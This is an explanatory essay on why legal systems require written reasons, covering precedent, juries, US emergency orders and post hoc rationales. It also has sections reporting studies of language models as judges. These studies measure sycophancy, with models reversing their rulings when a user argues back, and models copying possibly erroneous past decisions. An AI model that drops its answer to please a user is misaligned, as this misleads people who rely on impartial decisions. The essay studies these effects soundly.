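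Past decisions can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a court decides one case for the plaintiff and then a second for the defendant, even though the plaintiff's case was stronger in the second. Precedent can then require opposite outcomes in a third case. Lawyers usually deal with such conflicts by asking which decision is more recent or came from the higher court.

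Horty's model is exact only after somebody has sorted the facts into factors. Two days' notice is treated as ample in the first letter, and so as a factor for stopping the payment, but as too short in the second, and so as a factor for the claimant. The model provides no way to decide which is right, or whether a bus strike and a cancelled train both count as "transport failed". An official determined to stop the payment could argue that Adams and Clark differ from the present case because strikes are usually announced in advance and train cancellations are not.

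### Is one of the two decisions still right?

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought that even hard cases almost always have a right answer. In *Hard Cases* (1975) he imagined Hercules, a judge with unlimited time and ability. Hercules looks for the set of principles that best fits and justifies the law as a whole, including its statutes and past decisions, and decides the case by them. In the benefit case he would ask why the scheme requires appointments at all, how other parts of the law treat people who fail in a duty through no fault of their own, and which reading of "good cause" makes the best sense of both. He would then find that one of the two letters is better than the other.

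One of two decisions may be correct even when both are arguable. Two historians, for example, may make respectable cases for different dates of a letter that somebody wrote on one particular day. An official who finds that he could defend either result therefore has a reason to keep thinking, since he may be about to make a mistake.

Dworkin's argument doesn't show that a proper justification identifies the right answer. If Hercules would continue the payment, the first letter is wrong, but it rests on true facts and a possible reading of the rule, and an appeal body that only checks for legal error might not overturn the decision. A reader who sees only one letter cannot tell how strong the other would have been. Someone who reads both may still choose the worse one, because they lack Hercules's abilities.

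Some philosophers also doubt that there is always a best answer. John Finnis argued in *On Reason and Authority in Law's Empire* (1987) that fit and moral appeal are different scales, so asking which interpretation does best on both may be like asking for the novel that is both shortest and most romantic. Dworkin accepted that ties were possible but thought them very rare in a developed legal system. Finnis's objection is strongest when a decision weighs one person's hardship against treating everyone alike, because it is unclear how much hardship would equal a given amount of unfairness. But people do make and defend such comparisons, and some are plainly unreasonable, so in many cases some answers are worse than others even when the best is in doubt.

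### Language models with the same facts and different arguments

Researchers can give a language model the same case many times and change only the arguments, which they can hardly do with a judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. They took dissent as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

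Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The researchers tested 20 set-ups as judges, mostly the same models at different reasoning settings. Each judge received a summary of the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates. The advocates appeared on either side at random, so each would have won about half the time if argument quality made no difference.

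The choice of advocates made a difference to every judge. Averaged over all the pairings of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. The cases themselves still mattered, and each judge showed a statistically significant preference for one party in 6 to 14 of the 15 cases.

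Suttle and Lillis also asked each model to decide without hearing any arguments, then gave it the facts again with an argument for the party it had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, the largest commercial models they tested, changed their decisions in 7 to 19 per cent of trials, and the other models in 29 to 93 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 or 18 per cent of trials, depending on the reasoning setting. This rose to 55 or 66 per cent when the prompt also included its own earlier answer, followed by a user arguing for the other side. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

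A judge whom no argument could move would not be giving the parties a real hearing, and Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. But a decision that depends on which argument came first is harder to excuse. When Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between the two most unequal advocates with the order of the parties and arguments reversed, the winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge.

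The lowest of those figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 per cent, may be little more than chance. Even with no arguments, the model gave its usual answer only about 90 per cent of the time, so two runs of an identical prompt could disagree in up to 18 per cent of pairs. Chance is a less likely explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer at least 95 per cent of the time without arguments but changed its decision in 16 to 18 per cent of the reversed trials.

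The study had no human judges, so it cannot show whether people are easier or harder to persuade than the judge models. It is also unclear how much of the persuasion came from better law and how much from better writing. In all eight match-ups, an advocate model that had seen the real lawyers' arguments beat a copy of itself that had not. This suggests that legal content mattered, but most of the margins were small. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100 of 180 pairs. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models had. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest.

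### Changing the recorded precedents

A benefit office might also show a model its past decisions, hoping to treat like cases alike. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how such records affect a model's decisions in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. In one of their examples, a customer asks Steam, an online games shop, to refund a game because an update removed an online mode that the shop had advertised. He bought the game nine days earlier and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to the shop's discretion.

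The researchers showed this request to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three past cases that were nearly identical to it. When the record showed that the shop had denied all three, the model did not approve the new request in any of six tries. When they changed only the recorded decisions, to approvals, it approved the request in all six. In one of these approvals, its stated reason was that, "as in similar past cases", the missing mode was a valid ground for a discretionary refund. The policy had allowed discretionary refunds all along. This is a single example, and Yao and colleagues did not measure how the model's reasons changed across the other requests.

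One experiment tested DeepSeek on 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones. All the requests were close calls, which DeepSeek had approved in some preliminary trials and denied in others. Changing the recorded decisions from denials to approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points on average. The rise was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. On a separate set of invented policies, it was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 for both Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

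Yao and colleagues also varied the facts of the past cases, using one set that deserved approval under the policy and another that deserved denial. These are DeepSeek's approval rates for the new requests, which it approved 55 per cent of the time when it saw no past cases:

| Decisions recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
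| All approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| All denied | 6% | 29% |

Respect for precedent would produce some of this pattern. The approval rate is highest where the shop has approved weaker requests, so it should approve this one too, and lowest where it has denied stronger ones, so consistency favours denial. But precedent does not explain the middle row. In Horty's model, a past case with no recorded decision sets no priority, yet the facts alone moved approval by 26 points. The new request may have looked worse beside cases that clearly met the policy.

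That comparison could have been useful if it had exposed real weaknesses in the request. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests using the written policy. Past cases that deserved approval lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by about 25 points on requests these people would have approved and by about 23 points on requests they would have denied, so the past cases did not just correct over-generous decisions.

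The large effect of the recorded decisions depended on the past cases being near-copies of the request being decided. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, compared with 43 in the same run for near-copies of the request itself. On requests that were mostly not close calls, the change was 4 points. An office with varied files and mainly easy cases might therefore see much smaller shifts.

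Mistakes in the records could still spread. In a test on invented policies, the researchers reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, and DeepSeek's new decisions shifted 18 points toward the errors. The shift was 40 points when they reversed the decisions in the cases that the search system ranked highest. They then had a model decide each past case again without seeing the recorded outcome. This check reduced the shift to 10 points or less in an analysis they had not planned in advance. On the measure they had planned, the check missed their target, partly because the checking model also made mistakes.

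## Why do legal systems require written reasons?

A judge's written reasons may leave out what led her to the decision, and another judge could often have written equally respectable reasons for the opposite result. Courts and public bodies must still give reasons for many of their decisions. The usual argument for this requirement starts from the fact that nobody can observe a decision-maker's actual reasoning, even though that fact seems to make the written reasons worthless.

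### The opacity argument

On one view, the law requires written reasons because outsiders cannot check an official's thinking directly. They can instead check the written reasons against the evidence in the file, the rule and earlier decisions.

People can find out a lot about how an official reached a decision by questioning him under oath, reading his emails or comparing hundreds of his decisions. But courts rarely allow the questioning, so an official's reasoning stays hidden partly because of the law. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the US Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had set the maximum fees for livestock agents in Kansas City. The Supreme Court said that he should never have had to answer, just as a judge would not have to.

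Comparison works well for checking what the official wrote. The postal record may contradict his date for the notice, and anyone who knows the rule can spot an irrelevant reason. But comparison can't reveal an influence he left out. The file may not help either, because he probably compiled it. If the claimant telephoned to ask for another date and the official made no note of the call, the letter and the file will match, but both will be misleading.

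The weakest part of the argument is the step from the opacity of officials' thinking to a duty to give reasons. Written reasons are a poor way to find out what moved a judge, as the experiments with judges suggest, so the argument works only if readers want to know whether the decision is defensible. But then an official whose thinking was fully visible would also owe reasons, because a full account of how a bad night affected him would not tell the claimant why a strike is not good cause.

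People mostly do not have to explain their decisions, even though nobody else can see their reasoning. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue that society demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, it would be useful to know that the decision was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. For example, an investor may have to explain losing a client's money, but not losing his own savings. Explanations also take time. Newly qualified doctors must explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors usually need not, because they make fewer errors and their time is worth more. Outsiders have to check a text because they cannot see the reasoning itself, but the duty to produce that text comes from having power over someone else in a setting where a mistake can still be corrected.

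### What reasons let other people do

If the office wrote only that it had stopped the payment, the claimant would have to guess whether it doubted the strike happened, thought she could have planned around it, or held the earlier absence against her. She knows from the official's letter which point to answer. She can also judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues count as a benefit to both sides.

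An appeal court cannot find some kinds of error without stated reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights describes a 2009 Belgian murder case in which an anonymous witness had contradicted the defendant's account. Belgian law required other evidence to corroborate such testimony, but the jury had answered only "yes" when asked whether the defendant was guilty. Belgium's highest court, the Court of Cassation, could not tell whether the conviction rested mainly on the anonymous witness, so it could not check whether the trial court had obeyed the rule.

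The decision-maker may also catch an error while writing. Drawing on her years as a federal appeals judge in Washington, Patricia Wald reported in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that judges sometimes changed their rationale, or even the result, while drafting because the opinion they had planned "just won't write".

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, described a different effect in *Giving Reasons* (1995). When people give a reason for a decision, they typically give a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself" (quoted in Wasserman Rozen et al.). Suppose the office continues a payment "because the claimant's train was cancelled". That reason does not mention her name or the date, so it applies to anyone whose train is cancelled. An official who then stops the payment of a man in the same position must either find a relevant difference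 or admit that one of the two decisions was wrong. Schauer concluded that giving a reason commits the decider, at least provisionally, to deciding later cases the same way when the reason applies. A bare order to continue the payment creates a much weaker commitment, because nobody can tell which facts mattered. Horty's model of precedent makes this point precise, since the office in Clark was bound by the stated reason and not by the outcome.

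A decider can easily weaken the commitment. The office could give as its reason that "the train was cancelled, her child was ill and she telephoned at once", which would cover very few later cases. If it said only that it had considered "all the circumstances", the reason would cover almost none. The commitment also does little good if later claimants do not know about it. Benefit offices do not usually publish their letters, so the next claimant with a cancelled train may never hear of Clark.

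Judges behave as if published reasons bind them. According to Wald, federal appeal courts left 74 per cent of their opinions unpublished in the year to September 1994. These opinions usually gave a few sentences of reasoning, which nobody could cite as precedent. Wald had seen judges agree on an unpublished decision to avoid a public debate about the law, and would-be dissenters accept a result they disliked as long as it did not become a precedent. This supports Schauer's account of what reasons do, but it also means that the judges with the most to lose from a commitment may avoid making it.

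When many people apply one rule, they also need to know each other's reasons to apply it consistently. Wald pointed out that more than 800 federal judges were supposed to read the same laws the same way, and that neither the public nor a higher court could tell whether they did without knowing the reasons for each decision. In the benefit office, a colleague can follow the reasoning in an earlier letter, and a claimant who hears of it may learn to ask for another date. The people who wrote the rule can see that officials disagree about "good cause" and define it better.

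Finally, giving reasons shows respect for the person who loses and may help her accept the result. The European Court of Human Rights considers that reasons show the parties that they have been heard. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think this respect matters even when no appeal is possible, because the loser can still criticise the decision in public. Acceptance is a more doubtful goal, because a well-written letter can persuade a claimant to put up with a bad decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also cite evidence that an explanation can reduce trust in some decisions, which is a good result if the claimant trusts the office less because its argument is poor.

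### The main legal duties

The leading American case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), closely resembles that of the invented claimant. People in New York City challenged the city's practice of stopping welfare payments without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court held that they had a right to a hearing before the payments stopped, under the constitutional guarantee of due process, the fair procedure owed to a person when the state acts against her. The official had to base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at that hearing. To show this, he had to state his reasons and indicate the evidence he relied on, but he did not have to write a full opinion.

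*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited that ruling. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Court decided that he had not been entitled to one. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
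- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on being poor, and the decisions were based largely on medical reports, which officials could assess on paper. The agency had also sent Eldridge its provisional conclusion with reasons and invited him to reply. The test therefore allowed the government to omit a hearing for a claimant who already had reasons. The same test would usually favour giving reasons to someone like the invented claimant, because she may depend on the money, "good cause" is easy to misjudge, and writing a paragraph takes the office little work.

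English law has no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but fairness may require them in a particular case. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993), prisoners serving mandatory life sentences wanted to know how the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum period they would serve as punishment. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had to tell them what period the judges had recommended and give his reasons if he departed from it. Lord Mustill explained that a prisoner who knew only the facts of his case and the period set had almost no way to find out whether the decision had gone wrong.

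Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing but does not mention reasons. The European Court of Human Rights interprets it as requiring professional judges to state the grounds for their decisions with sufficient clarity. Judges need not answer every argument in detail, but they must make clear that they have dealt with the essential issues. How much they must write depends on the kind of decision.

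European Union law is more explicit, since Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union's legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions part of the right to good administration, but it applies to the Union's own institutions and agencies, so a national benefit office would not normally fall under it. Brandes (2026) notes in *Record Sufficiency* that the EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision is lawful in substance.

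Canada's Supreme Court went furthest in requiring courts to review the reasons themselves. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. She relied on an exception for children of people employed in Canada by a foreign government, but had not dealt with strong indications that the exception covered only employees with diplomatic immunity. The Court held that her decision was unreasonable. It said that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must justify the outcome in those reasons, and it is not enough that the outcome could be justified. The reasons must also explain more when the consequences for the person are more serious.

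### Reviewing the official's letter

Brandes separates four properties of a decision record that readers tend to confuse: whether it has the required form and content, whether it is specific enough to use, whether it accurately describes how the decision was made, and whether the decision was right. A reviewer can ask the same questions about the letter in which the official wrote that the strike was not good cause because the claimant had two days to arrange other transport and had missed an appointment before.

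Suppose the office requires every such letter to state the facts, the rule, the reason for the decision and how to appeal. The reviewer can see at once that the letter includes everything except how to appeal. Software could do the same check, but it would detect little else. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were blank. Because Brandes chose the defects, these figures illustrate a limit of the check but do not estimate its performance on real records.

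Reasons are adequate when they are full and specific enough for a reader who understands the rule to test and challenge the decision. The official's letter meets this standard fairly well, because the claimant can see that the decision depends on the two days and can challenge that point. But he did not explain what "good cause" means or what other transport he had in mind. If she told him that the bus was the only way out of her village, he ignored her main argument, and the reviewer should send the letter back.

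Real statements of reasons can fail to explain the decision. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. Brandes examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, so another reader might get a different count.

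The reviewer cannot tell from the letter whether it gives the official's actual reasons. A rested official who stopped the payment solely because of the two days' notice and the earlier absence could have written the same words. As Brandes points out, any procedure that relies only on the record must produce the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. The reviewer needs other evidence, preferably from a source the official does not control. A computer log, for example, might show that he finished the letter before he opened the claimant's note about the strike, but it would not show that he was tired.

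The reviewer needs more than the letter to judge whether the decision is right. The letter shows her which rule the official applied and which facts he thought relevant, but she has to check the postal record to confirm the two days, and earlier cases to see what the office has already decided. If Clark is among those cases, the payment should continue, however clearly the official wrote. The office could also be right to stop paying a man who simply forgot his appointment, and still send him a letter too vague to be adequate.

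### Juries

Juries decide some of the most serious criminal cases without giving reasons. Until a reform in 2010, the foreman of a Belgian jury read out an instruction that the law required jurors to decide only whether they were "inwardly convinced", and did not require them to explain how they had become convinced.

Richard Taxquet stood trial in Belgium with seven other people, and after more than two months a jury convicted him of murdering a politician. The jury answered 32 questions, including four about Taxquet, and it answered "yes" to all four. The questions were identical for all the defendants and referred to no specific facts. In 2009 a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair and said that juries should indicate precisely why they answered each question as they did.

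When the case went to the Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, several governments defended jury verdicts given without reasons. Belgium argued that jurors have their own legitimacy because they represent the people. Ireland argued that secret deliberations encourage frank discussion and that requiring reasons would change the nature of jury trials. The United Kingdom said that a British judge sums up the evidence and sets out the chain of reasoning the jury should follow, so a convicted person can understand the verdict from the trial as a whole.

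The Grand Chamber ruled unanimously for Taxquet in 2010, but on a narrower ground. It held that jurors need not give reasons if other safeguards, such as the judge's directions, precise questions to the jury and a right of appeal, prevent arbitrary verdicts and allow the accused to understand why he was convicted. In an earlier French case, the jury that tried the wartime official Maurice Papon had answered 768 questions, which made up for the lack of reasons. But Taxquet could not tell which evidence had convinced the jury or why it had found the murder premeditated, and he had no ordinary right of appeal.

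These safeguards give the defendant a possible justification for the verdict. An English judge's directions show what the jurors had to find to convict, but not which witnesses they believed. Whether that is enough remains controversial. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium*, a later case about a life sentence for murder, a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that the questions to the jury and two later judgments had together made the conviction understandable. The Grand Chamber agreed in 2016 by ten votes to seven. The dissenting judges thought that the jury's failure to give reasons for finding the defendant criminally responsible fell short of the *Taxquet* standard.

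Juries can give reasons. In Spain they list the facts they find proved and not proved, and briefly state the evidence for their verdict. The idea has met more resistance elsewhere. Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* reports that Geneva abolished jury trial after a rather unsuccessful attempt to make juries give reasons. An Irish judge who proposed asking a jury for its reasons gave up when both the prosecution and the defence objected.

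Belgian judges and jurors now write down the main reasons together after the jury has reached its verdict. Sverre Jebens, one of the Grand Chamber judges in *Taxquet*, doubted that such reasons could truly reflect the jurors' opinion, because the judges had not taken part in the jury's deliberations. Even if he was right, an appeal court could still use the reasons to check whether there was lawful evidence for the conviction.

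### The US Supreme Court's emergency orders

The US Supreme Court publishes long opinions in the cases it hears in full. It also decides emergency applications, in which a party typically asks it to suspend a lower court's order while the litigation continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* (2026), the Court usually decides these applications from short written arguments without a hearing, and often without giving reasons or revealing how the justices voted. The orders are provisional in theory, but an election or an execution may take place before any court can consider the case fully.

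The news organisation ProPublica counted 63 emergency decisions in the term that ended in October 2025, excluding routine procedural requests and death-penalty cases. The Court issued 56 signed decisions in argued cases in the same term. Emergency decisions had never before outnumbered signed ones in more than two decades of records. Only 17 per cent of the votes in the emergency decisions were public.

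KRDO, an American broadcaster, reports that the Court's defenders say it must rule on these applications and does not choose which ones the government files. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has argued that a full opinion at this stage "risks a lock-in effect" when the case returns for a proper hearing. If reasons commit the people who give them, as Schauer argues, justices who have had only a few days to think may be wise to give none. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, suggests that the justices may also give no reasons because a majority agrees on the result but not on the reasons for it.

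Justice Elena Kagan has replied that "courts are supposed to explain things", as quoted by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York. Unexplained orders are particularly awkward for lower courts. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in 2025 that the reasoning in the Court's emergency decisions binds them, but an order without reasons gives them only a result to follow. García Hernández, in *Orders without reasons*, describes how the Justice Department asked the Court to treat a three-paragraph order as binding. In a speech in April 2026, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned of "zombie proceedings", cases that continue in the lower courts although the justices appear to have made up their minds (Bloomberg Government, *Jackson Says Court's Emergency Orders Risk ‘Zombie’ Proceedings*, 2026).

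Barrett's argument is good against long opinions but weaker against short ones. In deciding whether to suspend an order, the Court considers both how likely the applicant is to win in the end and how much harm it would suffer in the meantime. Lower courts learn a great deal about the underlying law if the justices refuse because the applicant will probably lose, but nothing if they refuse because the harm is slight. The justices could say which reason applied in one sentence, without committing themselves to a full theory of the case.

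The Court sometimes explains its decisions, and some observers think it has done so more often in recent years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its record in 2026 is mixed at best. The law professor Stephen Vladeck wrote in *254. Four Things That (Really) Bother Me About “D.V.D. III”* that a new norm of giving reasons had seemed to be emerging. The Court then allowed the government, without explanation, to resume deporting people to countries other than their own. In September it stopped Missouri from using a new electoral map, again with no opinion and no record of the votes, according to ProPublica's *The New Supreme Court*.

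On the day before the November midterm elections, the justices took less than six and a half hours to reject, in one sentence, a request to stop California from counting the postal ballots of more than 20,000 voters. *Trump's winning streak in election cases ends* quotes a law professor who inferred that the government's case was exceptionally weak because the justices had not asked California to respond. He may well be right, but he had to rely on inference because the justices gave no reasons.

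A short refusal is easier to defend than a short order that overturns a lower court's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 9 November rejects a prisoner's application for bail in a single sentence. Writing reasons for every such application would take the justices a great deal of time, and a refusal generally leaves the lower court's decision in place, along with any reasons that court gave. When the justices suspend a carefully reasoned ruling without explanation, people cannot check the reasoning behind the decision that replaces it.

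Two bills in Congress would require written explanations in different cases. The Restoring Judicial Separation of Powers Act would require one when a court reverses a lower court's decision. The Shadow Docket Sunlight Act would require one for certain emergency orders, whether the Court grants or refuses the request, and would make each justice's vote public. The Court might satisfy either bill with a stock sentence that no lower court could use.

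## Must the stated reasons be the ones that decided the case?

The law seems inconsistent about reasons that come after a decision. Hutcheson said he decided hard cases on a hunch and worked out the argument afterwards, and no appeal court would have reversed him for that. But if a government agency's lawyers defend its decision with an argument the agency did not give at the time, a court will usually refuse to consider the argument, however good it is.

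The two sets of reasons are "post hoc" in different senses. Hutcheson wrote his after choosing the outcome but published them with the decision, while the agency's lawyers are offering theirs after the decision was issued. Courts accept reasons written after the choice if they are published with the decision, but are suspicious of reasons offered later. They seldom examine whether a judge's or an official's stated reasons produced the outcome.

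### The rule against late reasons

The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Federal Water Service, which controlled water, gas and electricity firms, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, to reorganise. While its plans were before the SEC, its managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only if the managers gave up those shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest. It said it was only applying principles that courts had established for people in positions of trust.

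In the Supreme Court, the SEC conceded that courts had never barred managers from buying shares just because they were managers. It defended the order on a different ground, its long experience of reorganisations, in which managers control the timing and can take advantage of it. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that the SEC could act on such experience. But the SEC had not done so when it made the order, and the Court would judge it only on the grounds the SEC had relied on at the time.

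Frankfurter acknowledged that appeal courts treat judges more leniently than agencies. If a trial judge reaches the correct result for a wrong reason, the appeal court supplies the right reason and upholds the result, because sending the case back would waste time. It can do this because it has the authority to answer the legal question itself. But Congress had left the SEC to decide what is fair to investors in a utility company, and a court cannot decide that for the SEC, just as it cannot find a fact that only a jury may find. Judges who upheld the order on a policy the SEC had never adopted would be making the SEC's decision for it, so the rule in *Chenery* is mainly about who has the authority to decide and only indirectly about honesty.

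Justice Hugo Black complained in dissent that the Court was sending the case back to make the SEC "use more words". Later events partly supported him. The SEC heard no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, an appeal ruling issued between the two Supreme Court decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947) then upheld the order, noting that the SEC had recast its rationale and reached the same result. The managers lost on much the same ground that the SEC's lawyers had offered the first time. But the SEC itself had now adopted that ground, so other companies could hold the agency to it in the next reorganisation.

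Sometimes an agency gives no reasons. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and he had not explained why he thought there was none. The government offered sworn statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court dismissed them as "post hoc rationalizations", meaning reasons given after the decision, whether or not they were true. It told the trial court to review the decision on the papers that had been before the Secretary. If those papers did not show why he had made the decision, the court could ask the officials to explain, or even make them testify.

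### Elaborating an old reason or adding a new one

An agency whose reasons are too thin can often improve them, within limits the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and let them apply for permission to work. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, announced that she was ending it. The only reason she gave was that the programme was unlawful, as the Attorney General had advised her the day before.

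A trial court found this inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller explanation. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, replied in June 2018. She left Duke's decision in place and repeated that the programme was unlawful. She added that the department should avoid such a programme even if its legality was only doubtful, and that it had policy reasons for ending this one, including a preference for deciding each case individually.

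The U.S. Supreme Court held that when a court sends a decision back, the agency can explain more fully the reasons it had when it acted, without adding new ones. Or it can make a new decision for any reasons it likes, but then it must follow whatever procedure a new decision requires. Nielsen had chosen to explain Duke's decision, so the Court ignored her policy reasons and her point about legal doubt. It treated legal doubt as a different reason from Duke's claim of illegality, not a milder version of it, because an agency can choose to accept legal doubt but presumably has to act on illegality. Duke's own reason failed because it concerned the work permits and other benefits that came with the programme, and did not explain why she should also end the protection from deportation.

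The benefit official would face the same choice if a reviewer sent his letter back. He wrote that two days was enough time to arrange other transport, and he could now support that reason by adding that a train runs from a station a mile from the claimant's house. But to rely on a new reason, such as that she should have telephoned, the office would have to reopen the case, hear her answer and issue a new decision that she could appeal.

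In his dissent in *Regents*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the rule was aimed at lawyers who invent arguments in court, not at a Cabinet Secretary's official explanation. The majority replied that the problem was "the timing, not the speaker". Kavanaugh also found it odd to refuse to read Nielsen's memorandum and then return the case to her department, which could relabel the memorandum and reissue it. He expected the ruling to cause only some delay.

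The majority answered that a new decision gives the public a chance to respond, that considering only reasons given at the time increases confidence that they are not just "convenient litigating position[s]", and that late reasons make everyone respond to a justification that keeps changing. Nielsen wrote after three courts had found faults in Duke's explanation, so she knew which gaps to fill. As Brandes notes, a record written later may be accurate, but readers cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. Readers often cannot tell with a prompt record either. A reason given at the time therefore deserves more confidence only in that it was not tailored to a known attack.

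The public's chance to respond mattered more in this case. The Regulatory Review's *A Dream Deferred* (2020) observed that the ruling left the government ample room to try again. But the department had not ended the programme when President Biden took office in January 2021 and ordered it to continue. Duke's reason had let the administration say that the law left it no choice. A fresh decision on policy grounds would have required it to say that it wanted the programme gone and to take the blame.

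### Ermakov

English courts take a similar but more flexible approach. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council had refused to house a homeless man because it considered that he had made himself homeless intentionally. When he challenged the decision, a housing officer swore that the council's real reasons were different from those in its letter. The Court of Appeal would not accept the new reasons and quashed the decision. It said later evidence should generally clarify the stated reasons and not fundamentally change them. For example, an authority may correct a typing error or restore words it left out by accident.

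Nobody in the case had suggested that the officer was making up his reasons after the event. The court nevertheless held the council to its letter, which the officer himself said did not reflect his actual reasoning, and excluded his later explanation, which might well have been accurate. This makes sense only if the main purpose of the letter was to tell the applicant what he had to answer. The court thought that if authorities could replace their reasons once a case began, applicants could not decide whether to sue and authorities would write more carelessly.

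### A good reason that was not the real one

None of this settles what a court should do when an agency gives an acceptable reason at the right time but evidence shows that it was not the reason for the decision. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross had decided to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census. NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* reports that he overruled the unanimous advice of Census Bureau experts. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

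The trial judge found that Ross had been looking into the question long before the Justice Department showed any interest, according to Courthouse News. Ross's staff first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. Ross himself eventually approached the Attorney General.

The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) summarises the ruling as holding that the rationale was "reasonable and reasonably explained" but unlawful because it was contrived. An honest Secretary could therefore have made the same decision for the reason Ross gave. Take Care's *Thoughts on the Chief's Strategy in the Census Case* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that the law requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise "genuine justifications for important decisions".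 Accepting contrived reasons would defeat that purpose. The Court sent the case back to the department, which soon had to print the forms, and the census went ahead without the question.

Roberts did not require agencies to disclose everything that influenced them. In the extract in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), he distinguishes Ross's decision from a typical one, which an agency may make for both stated and unstated reasons. Ross had stated only one reason, and it seemed to have played no part in his decision. The benefit official's letter would pass this test even if the reviewer learned about his bad night, because the two days' notice helped persuade him.

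Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and that it had opened "a Pandora's box", according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, also argues that the ruling was wrong, because the statute that governs federal agencies does not forbid pretextual explanations. A rule against contrived reasons would be hard to apply if every opponent of an agency could demand to search its emails, but a court that already has the evidence, as this one did, does not have to decide whether to allow such a search. Roberts himself said that courts rarely see so full a record of an informal decision, and that this is how it should be.

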